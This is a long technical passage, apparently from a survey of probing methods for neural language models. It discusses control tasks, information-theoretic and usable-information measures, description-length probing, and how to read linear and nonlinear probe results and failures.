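Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controls but object to control tasks. They point out that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. It returns the tag a word had in training or, for a new word, the most common tag overall. If 3 percent of the held-out tokens were new words and the most common tag covered 15 percent of tokens, the table would be right $1 - 0.03 \times 0.85$, or about 97.5 percent, of the time. The task also removes all ambiguity, so a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English, always gets the same tag. Pimentel and colleagues consider the task rather trivial and unlike natural language.

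Hewitt and Liang could accept much of this, since they designed the task so that only memorising would solve it. The objection is stronger against using selectivity to choose a probe. That practice favours probes that memorise poorly, and Pimentel and colleagues question why that is desirable. Knowing a language involves both generalising and learning thousands of words individually. A probe that can do both might have lower selectivity than a worse probe, even if memorising contributed nothing to its score on the real task.

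The two sides also disagree about some of the probes' errors. Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten nonlinear tagging probes. The nonlinear ones were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they more often mislabeled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detects signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combines them into a category that the network had not formed. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe makes fewer errors in total, so the linear one must mislead researchers more often. But Hewitt and Liang are asking whether the distinction comes from the network or the probe, and total accuracy cannot settle that because a probe can learn a correct distinction by itself.

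A high control score shows how much a probe can memorise when it has no alternative, but not how much it memorises when the labels are real. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* describes a way to measure the latter. The experimenter randomly splits the training sentences in half and trains the probe on one half. "Seen" words occur only in that half and "unseen" words only in the other, so the two groups are equally rare on average. The effect of memorising is the difference in the probe's test accuracy between the two groups.

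The experiment used a Czech-to-English translation model. With 50 training sentences, a linear probe on static word vectors tagged 98.5 percent of seen words correctly and 74.3 percent of unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank to about 5 points. On vectors that include context, the gap never exceeded 4.4 points, even for a probe with a hidden layer of 512 units, and it disappeared for a linear probe trained on 30,000 sentences. So a probe can have a large capacity for memorising and make little use of it. But the method can hardly test common words, because a word that occurs in ten training sentences has only about one chance in a thousand of landing entirely in a given half. Common words are also the easiest to memorise, because they appear so often in training.

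### Changing the input instead of the labels

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different control, which keeps the real labels but uses a "control function" to replace each contextual vector with one that depends only on the word type. They then measure how much better a probe does with the original vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that this control and the control task are almost equivalent. A probe's cross-entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the vector is known, plus the amount by which the probe falls short of the best possible predictor. Each control subtracts one cross-entropy from another, so its error is the difference between two such shortfalls. If the randomisation is perfect, the two controls' errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz also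 use this division to defend Hewitt and Liang's original question, which Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy, because a low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned its task well.

The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, which would be true if every token had its own random label. In Hewitt and Liang's task, though, the word type determines the label, and a probe can recover the word type from the vector. No probe could reach 92.8 percent accuracy on the control task otherwise. A perfect probe would therefore predict every label with certainty, so the control task's cross-entropy consists entirely of the probe's shortfall. Hewitt and Liang may have wanted to measure exactly this, but the proof doesn't cover their case.

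The experiments also show less agreement between the two criteria than the summary's "highly agree" suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings, and the rank correlation between selectivity and the gain from the control function was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They argue that this is on a par with the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these figures are close to zero, which more naturally suggests that no two of the criteria rank probes in much the same order.

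### Properties of phrases and sentences

A control task needs units that recur. It works for words because a word like "walk" appears in both the training and held-out data with the same random tag. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built such a task for part-of-speech tagging in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. Using a probe with 50 hidden units on seven language models, they found positive selectivity at every layer for every language except Igbo. They also probed for names of people and places and for the topics of news articles, but compared against untrained networks for both tasks. They saw no obvious way to extend the random labels to names of more than one word, and considered control tasks inapplicable to whole texts.

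Belinkov also finds it unclear how to apply control tasks to sentences. Hardly any sentence occurs twice, so if each one gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training helps it at test time, and the control no longer measures memorisation.

Control tasks can sometimes assign random labels to units larger than single words. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) probes for the grammatical phrase that joins two words, and assigns a random label to each pair of word types. This control task is harder than the one for single words because there are many more pairs and each pair is rarer. A probe will therefore have a higher selectivity on pairs even if it extracts the real property no better, so selectivities from different tasks are not directly comparable.

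In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), the recurring unit is position in the text. They probe the vectors that a language model produces while it writes out its reasoning, and predict which of these would lead to the correct answer if inserted into a run without written reasoning. A probe might simply learn which positions tend to be useful. One of their controls gives each position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing the label for each position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. This preserves any link between position and label but removes any other link between the vectors and their labels, so a probe that relied on position alone would do equally well before and after the shuffle.

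### Why shuffling example by example answers a different question

Many recent papers report a control that uses random labels without the rule about word types, which changes what the control can detect. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, "walk" has the same random tag throughout the training and test data, so a probe can label it correctly by memorising the tag. If the experimenter instead shuffles the labels token by token, each occurrence of "walk" gets an unrelated tag. Memorising tags then doesn't help on held-out data, and accuracy there falls to chance however powerful the probe.

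A chance score on shuffled labels therefore doesn't show whether the probe can memorise. Huq and colleagues, who predict whether a set of documents answers a question, also trained their probes on shuffled labels. Across 13 models, accuracy on the shuffled labels averaged 0.332, about chance for a task with three labels, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels. As in a permutation test, this is good evidence that the activations and the real labels are dependent. But a probe that had learned a separate answer for each recurring document or topic would have produced the same result.

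*Cosine Misleads* (2026) explicitly follows Hewitt and Liang in studying models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It assigns each question a random letter from A to D and attributes any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity. But because each question gets its own random letter, control accuracy on held-out questions will be about 25 percent whatever the capacity. "Selectivity" is therefore accuracy minus 25 points, and the reported selectivity of over 25 points means only that the probe was right more than about half the time. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, also reports selectivity, after shuffling whole sequences of labels between examples, and the control again stays at its baseline.

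*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) makes the mistaken inference explicitly. It studies systems that turn database entries into sentences, and tests whether a probe can tell from the internal vectors that the sentence will leave something out. Its probes did much worse when trained on randomised labels, and it concludes that they "are not just memorising the training set". But a probe that had memorised which names the system tends to omit would also do worse, because randomising the labels removes the regularity it had memorised.

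A probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels does reflect its capacity, as Cover's formula shows for linear probes. Hewitt and Liang mention experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2017) that showed the same for neural networks.

Random labels can also show that a score is too easy to reach. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained nonlinear probes to predict an object's colour from a model's activations, and counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the probe's ten best guesses. The data contained only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which words were colours, without learning anything about the object. In one Llama model, the probe scored 0.824 with the real labels and 0.882 with the control labels. The control score also matched or beat the real score in the other five models. The study rightly discarded all six results, which would have counted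 as successes without the control.

### Splitting by word type

A more direct defence against memorising words is to test the probe only on words it has not trained on. *Improving Hypernymy Detection* splits its word pairs this way, following Levy and colleagues, but adds that the validation set also needs its own vocabulary. When the validation set shared words with the training set, tuning selected the settings that memorised best, and results on new words suffered. The split shrinks the dataset, because any pair whose two words fall into different sets must be discarded.

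In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) train linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple", from the activations of language models that are bad at counting letters themselves. Instead of using a control task, they split the data so that no word occurs in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They argue that this split makes memorising impossible, especially for words that the model processes in several pieces, because a new word is a new combination of pieces.

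The split prevents the probe from reusing a count stored for a whole word, but the probe could still store typical counts for stems and endings and apply them to new words. For example, "apple" and "apples" are different word types with the same number of p's, and many words share an ending. Grouping related spellings, which lowered the scores in *Learning to Read Out*, would be a stricter test.

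If a probe succeeds on new words, the vectors of different nouns must share something that distinguishes them from the vectors of verbs. This is much closer to what researchers mean when they say a network represents part of speech. Success on new words does not show that the network uses the sentence to work out the tag, because static vectors of similar words also resemble each other. Testing that requires holding the word constant and varying its use, as Houghton and colleagues did with "walk".

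For vectors that depend on context, the split is also hard to make. The network needs whole sentences, and any two sets of sentences share words such as "the" and "of". Testing only on words that never occur in the training sentences leaves mostly rare words. Bisazza and Tump instead divided the vocabulary at random, trained the probe on tokens from one half and tested it on tokens from the other, and repeated this with several divisions. *Measuring Memorization Effect* warns that some information may still leak between the training and test words, because a training word's vector can contain traces of neighbouring words reserved for testing.

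The same idea works for whole texts if the experimenter can identify what recurs in them. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probe language models for factors that affect blame, such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. Many of their stories come from a few templates, so a probe might learn that one kind of story usually involves an intentional act. They therefore sort these stories into eight types of scenario and test each probe on a type absent from its training data. They also train probes on shuffled labels. These probes stay near chance, but they would do so even if the ordinary probes had memorised every template, so only the split by scenario type tests whether the probes work on an unfamiliar kind of story. For intention and obligation, the best probes were right nearly 90 percent of the time. However, this figure also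 includes a second set of stories, based on posts by real people, which Yu and colleagues split at random.

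## Information that is present and information that can be extracted

Control tasks favour small probes, because a small probe can learn less by itself. Pimentel and colleagues used information theory to argue that researchers should instead use the best-performing probe they can train, however large it is. The mathematics behind this advice is sound, but it also implies that a network's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does, which would make it pointless to probe for grammar. Most replies accept the mathematics but change what a probe is meant to measure, from the information a representation contains to the information a given kind of probe can extract from it.

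### Entropy, mutual information and the best probe

The entropy of a property $Y$ is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks at the network:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

If nouns and verbs are equally common, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90 percent of the words are nouns, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because "noun" is usually right. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after one has seen the representation $R$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

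$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

The mutual information between $R$ and $Y$ is zero exactly when they are independent, so a representation encodes a property in the minimal sense exactly when the mutual information is above zero. In the earlier example where no probe could be more accurate than a constant guess, seeing the vector lowers the uncertainty about $Y$ from 0.47 to 0.36 bits, so the mutual information is 0.11 bits.

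Nobody can compute $H(Y \mid R)$ directly for a real network, because that would require the true probability of every label for every possible vector. A probe supplies estimated probabilities $q(y \mid r)$ instead. Its expected cross-entropy on fresh data splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
H_q(Y \mid R) &= -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(y \mid r)\right] \\
&= -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(y \mid r)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid r)}{q(y \mid r)}\right] \\
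&= H(Y \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line adds and subtracts the logarithm of the true probability. The last term of the third line, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The probe's cross-entropy can therefore never be lower than the true conditional entropy, and it follows that

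$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues applied this bound to multilingual BERT, a Google language model that processes a whole sentence at once. In their English data, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and their best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. Apart from sampling error, BERT's vectors must therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A better probe would raise this lower bound toward the true value, but no probe could raise it above that value. There is therefore no reason to use a weaker probe if the aim is to estimate mutual information.

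### Why a representation contains as much as its input

The more surprising result depends on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. For any function $c$,

$$I(Y;R) \ge I(Y;c(R))$$

Anyone who has $R$ can compute $c(R)$, so they can predict $Y$ at least as well as someone who has only $c(R)$. A network's activations are a function of the sentence $S$, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does.

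Pimentel and colleagues add the assumption that no two inputs share a representation. Some function $g$ must then lead back from the activations to the sentence, even if no one knows how to compute it. This gives

$$I(Y;S) \;\ge\; I(Y;R) \;\ge\; I(Y;g(R)) \;=\; I(Y;S)$$

The first step applies the inequality to the network, which turns $S$ into $R$. The second step applies it to $g$, which turns $R$ back into $S$. The last step holds because $g(R)$ is the sentence $S$. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms must be equal, and therefore $I(Y;R) = I(Y;S)$.

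Pimentel and colleagues call their assumption mild, since there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. This makes it unlikely that two sentences share a vector but doesn't rule it out, because a network could in principle give every sentence the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved the assumption for the usual kind of language model, a transformer that reads from left to right. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two vectors differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid that set with probability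 one, and they show that a finite number of training steps will not move the weights into it.

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among about five billion pairs of texts in several models. They found none. They also recovered texts from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Their algorithm tries candidate words at each position, runs the network on them and keeps the word that reproduces the stored vector. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error. Ordinary probes do nothing similar, because they have only the vectors and their labels, whereas the algorithm has the network's weights and can run the network any number of times.

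The proof also applies to an untrained network. Measured by mutual information, a network with random weights encodes as much about the grammar of its input as the best language model.

### The same argument applied to encrypted text

Mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract information, as an example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows. Suppose someone encrypts a text with RSA, a standard method whose encryption key is public. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the original from the encrypted version, so the two versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the text's topic or the part of speech of its fourth word. But neither a person reading the encrypted text nor a classifier of realistic size could predict such labels better than by guessing.

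An encryption program also satisfies the assumption that no two inputs share a representation. If we treated the program as a neural network and its output as the representation, the proof would still hold, and we would have to conclude that the program encodes all of English grammar. This is true in the minimal sense of "encode", but it is clearly not what researchers hope to learn when they probe a language model.

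Neuroscientists call a similar problem "decoding from the retina". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that if a later stage of visual processing contains information about which object a person sees, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the retina contains it too, but this does not mean that the retina recognises objects.

### What the estimates for BERT showed

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless estimated the mutual information in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. They used fastText's static word vectors as a baseline. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's, because a BERT vector identifies the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The table shows the results for three of the languages,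 in bits.

| Language and property | Entropy of the labels | Left after fastText | Left after BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Korean, part of speech | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| English, dependency label | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Korean, dependency label | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Turkish, dependency label | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

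For part of speech, BERT beat the baseline in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9 percent of the label entropy in each. A dependency label names the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, such as subject or object, and depends more on the rest of the sentence than part of speech does. BERT beat the baseline on dependency labels in all eleven languages, but the largest gain was 12 percent, in English, and the gain was below 5 percent in five languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

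These gains look small because of the choice of denominator. The 12 percent for English is 0.55 bits out of the full 4.48, most of which the word alone resolves. The fastText probe left 1.00 bit unresolved, and the BERT probe resolved more than half of that.

For part of speech in Turkish, BERT's figure is 0.13 bits lower than that of the fastText vector, which could be computed from BERT's representation. The two figures can't both be mutual information, because a representation contains at least as much information as anything computed from it. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the BERT probe fell further short of the ideal than the fastText probe did. The best of 50 large probes, trained on about 38,000 words, must have missed at least 0.13 bits of the information in BERT. Each figure in such a comparison is only a lower bound, so the representation with the higher figure doesn't necessarily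 contain more information.

Perfect probes would not have helped much either. With them, the difference between BERT and the baseline would be the information that the sentence gives about the tag beyond what the word gives. This is a fact about Turkish or English, and it would be the same for any network whose vectors identify the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion too. They also accept that a network may make syntactic information easier to extract, and they recommend that researchers study ease of extraction instead, but they leave open how to define it.

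*Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how language models represent what they are about to do, takes the same view of the purpose of probing. A network's hidden states cannot contain information that is absent from the complete input, so the purpose is to find out how the network organises that information.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues had already proposed a definition that fits this purpose. It replaces the ideal predictor with the best one from a stated family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. Two quantities are needed. One is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach when it sees the representation, and the other is the lowest it can reach without it:

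$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\right]$$

Here $f[r](y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to label $y$ after seeing the vector $r$, and $\varnothing$ means that it sees nothing. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

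$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ must include predictors that ignore the representation, such as a linear probe with its weights set to zero, so that usable information is never negative. Usable information is zero if the representation and the property are independent, and it equals mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor. For linear regression with a fixed amount of noise, it is proportional to the variance of the property times R-squared, so this familiar probe score already measures usable information.

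Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. For example, under the rule described earlier, a word is a verb exactly when one of two activations is 1 and the other is 0. If the four combinations are equally common, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two activations determine it completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear probe gives every word a probability of 0.5 of being a verb, so its log loss is 1 bit per word. The linearly usable information is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$.

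Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$, which is 1 for verbs and 0 for nouns. A linear probe on this single number can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to 0, so the linearly usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after this layer. The layer changes the form of the information, just as decrypting a message makes its contents usable by a reader. This is also how Alain and Bengio's probes could improve from layer to layer although no layer added information about the picture.

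Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error in estimating usable information when the family of predictors has limited complexity. For linear regression with bounded weights and data, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

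However, every result depends on the chosen family of predictors. A representation can have a lot of usable information for one family and none for another. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that comparisons between networks also depend on the family. Two representations can appear different under a restricted predictor but identical under a more flexible one.

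The definition also does not account for how much data the probe needs, because it takes the best member of the family, whether or not anyone could find it with 500 examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) treats the probe as an agent that starts with a prior belief about its weights and updates it after seeing $N$ labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which access to the representation then lowers the agent's cross-entropy. Under suitable conditions, it approaches the usable information as $N$ grows, and it approaches the mutual information if the true distribution is among those the agent can represent.

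Bayesian mutual information can be negative when there is little data. This happened with BERT and similar models when there were few training examples for dependency labels. The probe overfitted the models' long vectors and did worse than a probe that used only the frequency of each label. FastText vectors, by contrast, improved the probe's predictions even with little data. The paper partly corrects an earlier argument that Pimentel and Cotterell had helped make. They write that the earlier analysis described only the limit of unlimited data, in which there would be no point in using a pretrained network.

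### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how few bits Alice, who has the vectors and their labels, needs to send the labels to Bob, who has only the vectors. Once both have a probe that gives each correct label a probability $p$, she can send that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the labels together take about as many bits as the probe's total cross-entropy. Bob does not start with the probe, so a fair count must also include the number of bits needed to send it to him, which is large if the probe has to memorise a long list of words.

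Voita and Titov use two ways to account for it. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of an exact value, and the length of the message is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[C(w)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, $\beta$ is the one that training arrives at, and $C(w)$ is the total cross-entropy, in bits, of a probe with weights $w$ on all the labels. The first term is the cost of the probe. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions is cheap, because Alice can send it imprecisely. The second term is the cost of the labels given the probe. Training minimises the sum, and with the version that Voita and Titov use, it also removes units that are not worth their cost.

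In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, using the same procedure and random seed, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way. With $K$ possible labels, $m$ blocks and $t_1$ labels in the first block, the length is

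$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}(\text{labels in block } j+1)$$

where $\theta_j$ stands for the probe trained on the first $j$ blocks. A representation from which a probe learns quickly gives a short message.

For example, suppose we split 100 noun-or-verb labels into blocks of 10, 40 and 50. The first block takes 10 bits to encode with either representation. With representation A, a probe trained on those 10 labels gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, or 0.152 bits per label. With representation B, the probe gives correct labels a probability of only 0.6 after training on 10 labels, or 0.737 bits per label, and reaches 0.9 after training on 50.

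| | 10 labels | 40 labels | 50 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A | 10.0 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 23.7 bits |
| Representation B | 10.0 | 29.5 | 7.6 | 47.1 bits |

On the last block, both probes classify every word correctly with the same confidence, so neither accuracy nor cross-entropy would distinguish the two representations. The description length is about twice as long for B because B's probe needed more examples.

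Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before the network mixes in any context. The first figure in each cell is for the real tags, and the second is for the control task with random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
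|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of "walk" also depends on the sentence, which these vectors leave out. But the random tags take 267 kilobits to send, compared with 163 for the real ones. The variational code also produces a much larger probe for the random tags, with 214 and 137 units left in its inner layers, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags. Real tags follow regularities that a small probe can express, such as different nouns having similar vectors.

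Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, and with another seed the order was reversed. Description length was always shorter for the first layer. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones in eight of the ten settings that Voita and Titov tried, but the real tags always took fewer bits to send.

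The two codes do not always agree, though. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers have random weights. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code on the second layer took 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one, so by this measure training had made the property slightly harder to extract. The online code took 55 and 65 kilobits, which implies that training had made it easier to extract. For most of the other tasks, both codes were clearly shorter for the trained network.

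The ranking can also depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose a probe learns as slowly from a representation C as from B, but then gives the correct labels a probability of 0.99. After 50 labels, C has needed 23.4 more bits than A. It then needs 0.1375 fewer bits per label, so its total falls below A's after about 220 labels. A researcher with 100 labels would therefore prefer A, but would prefer C with 1,000. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) found that such dependence on dataset size occurs in practice, for accuracy as well as description length. It proposes fixing a target loss in advance and measuring how much it takes to learn a predictor that reaches it. If there are too few data to reach the target, the method marks the result as inconclusive. The researcher has to choose the target, and different uses of a representation may call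 for different targets.

### Linear or nonlinear probes

Under these measures, whether a probe should be simple depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher who claims only that a representation encodes a property can use a large nonlinear probe, which gives a better lower bound on the mutual information. The arguments for linear probes concern stronger claims.

The usual argument for linear probes is that they have too little capacity to solve the task by themselves. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason for using them to look for directions and angles in language models. Nonlinear probes in the same study were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers did best. The argument holds only to a degree, however, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also memorised many of the random tags.

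*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) offers a better reason. It proposes that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that reads the representation, because that form limits what the network could use. A language model's last step is a linear layer followed by a softmax, so a linear probe is the right choice for the last layer of activations. In the middle of the network, more complex components read the representation, so by the same principle the probe there should be more complex.

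*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) starts from the fact that the coordinates of a representation are partly arbitrary. It proves that if two networks give the same output scores for every input, then under standard conditions an invertible linear map plus a shift turns the final activations of one into those of the other. If a probe family can detect a property in one network, the same family should therefore be able to detect it in the other. Linear probes meet this requirement, but probes restricted to a few individual activations do not. If the probes must also form a finite-dimensional linear space of functions, the only families that qualify are polynomials up to some degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case.

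Without the second requirement, the theorem would also allow nonlinear probes with a fixed number of hidden units, because their first layer can absorb any such change of coordinates. The requirement excludes them because the sum of two such probes may need more hidden units. Lee and Kondor also note that the exact symmetry is specific to the final layer, and that deeper parts of the network may have other symmetries.

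One experiment shows that nonlinear probes can extract information that linear probes miss, and also why people distrust them. The probes used the activations of small Pythia models to decide whether a subject and a verb agree in number. A linear probe can detect whether each word is singular or plural, but a weighted sum of the two results cannot determine whether they match. In the largest model, a linear combination of such scores reached an AUC of 0.755, while a probe that could multiply two weighted sums reached 0.955. A full quadratic probe includes the successful probe as a special case, but it overfitted and reached only 0.872, so a larger family of probes can extract less from the same data.

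The subjects and verbs in this experiment came from different sentences, so the network had never processed them together and could not have computed whether they agreed. Its representations supplied the grammatical number of each word, and the probe compared them. Barez and colleagues call such a property "computable from" the representation and reserve "encoded in" for something stronger. The pair of vectors does encode agreement in the minimal sense, but the experiment clearly shows that a probe can predict a property the network did not compute.

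Linear probes can also miss structure that is present in a representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which replacing a linear method for recovering a sentence's grammatical tree with a nonlinear one improved accuracy in several languages. A network with nonlinear layers need not represent every property along a straight direction.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) suggests that researchers report how accuracy changes with the probe's complexity, rather than look for one right level. This is the most informative approach when there is enough data. A linear probe might find one property with 100 examples, while only a large probe trained on 100,000 can find another. Both properties may be encoded, but they are not equally available to whatever uses the representation next.

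### What a failed probe shows

A probe that predicts a property well on fresh data shows that the representation encodes it, but the property may still be encoded when the probe does poorly. The probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property, and a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount. The probe may fail because the property is missing, because the probe's family of functions cannot extract it, because there were too few examples, or because training went badly.

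An example from *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) involves several of these possibilities. The researchers used probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would solve a mathematics problem, based on activations recorded before the model began to answer. The model has three settings for how much it reasons. In one task, the probe predicted whether the most common answer among five attempts would be correct. In another, it predicted the share of attempts that would succeed, and was scored by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering of the problems and 0 means no relation.

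| Reasoning setting | Correct by majority vote: linear AUC | Correct by majority vote: nonlinear AUC | Share of successes: linear correlation | Share of successes: nonlinear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

As reasoning increased from low to high, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but the nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the signal remained in the activations and had become less linear. Someone who used only linear probes might conclude instead that most of the information had gone.

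That reading is reasonable, with two reservations. First, a model that reasons longer fails on different problems, so the property changed with the setting and the linear probe had a different task each time. Second, the AUC is an average over three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 problems. At the high setting the model solved 28 of these (93.3 percent), so that benchmark's AUC depends on how the probe ranked the two failures. A difference of 0.36 there would account for the whole gap of 0.12 between the probes.

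For the share of successes at the high setting, the nonlinear probe's correlation was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal may have become less accessible. The low nonlinear score does not support this, because two hidden ReLU units are enough to reproduce any linear probe, and this probe had 256. It could therefore have reached a correlation of about 0.40, but training did not find that solution. The training set for this task had only 640 problems, which is probably too few for a probe of that size. The fall in the linear probe's correlation from 0.58 to 0.40 is better evidence that the property became harder to predict.

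Results from methods that read activations without training on the property need even more careful interpretation. The logit lens applies a language model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer to see which word they favour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) subtracts the logit lens's accuracy from that of a trained nonlinear probe and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the information could equally be encoded linearly, in a direction the output layer does not use, in which case a trained linear probe would find it.

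*Steerable but Not Decodable* applied a series of readout methods to six models on twelve tasks. In 10 of the 72 combinations, the logit lens failed to find the right answer, even though adding a suitable vector to the activations made the model give it. A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of these ten, and none of the methods found it in the other five. With the logit lens alone, the study would have counted all ten as cases in which the answer could not be decoded.

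A probe's failure to recover a property is more informative when the experimenter has ruled out the ordinary reasons for failure. If the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of examples, easily recovers a comparable property from the same vectors, the method works on those vectors. If the failing probe's score has also stopped improving as the training set grows, more data are unlikely to help. A linear probe's training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, so its failure under these conditions is good evidence that the vectors contain little linearly usable information about the property, though another family of probes might still extract it.

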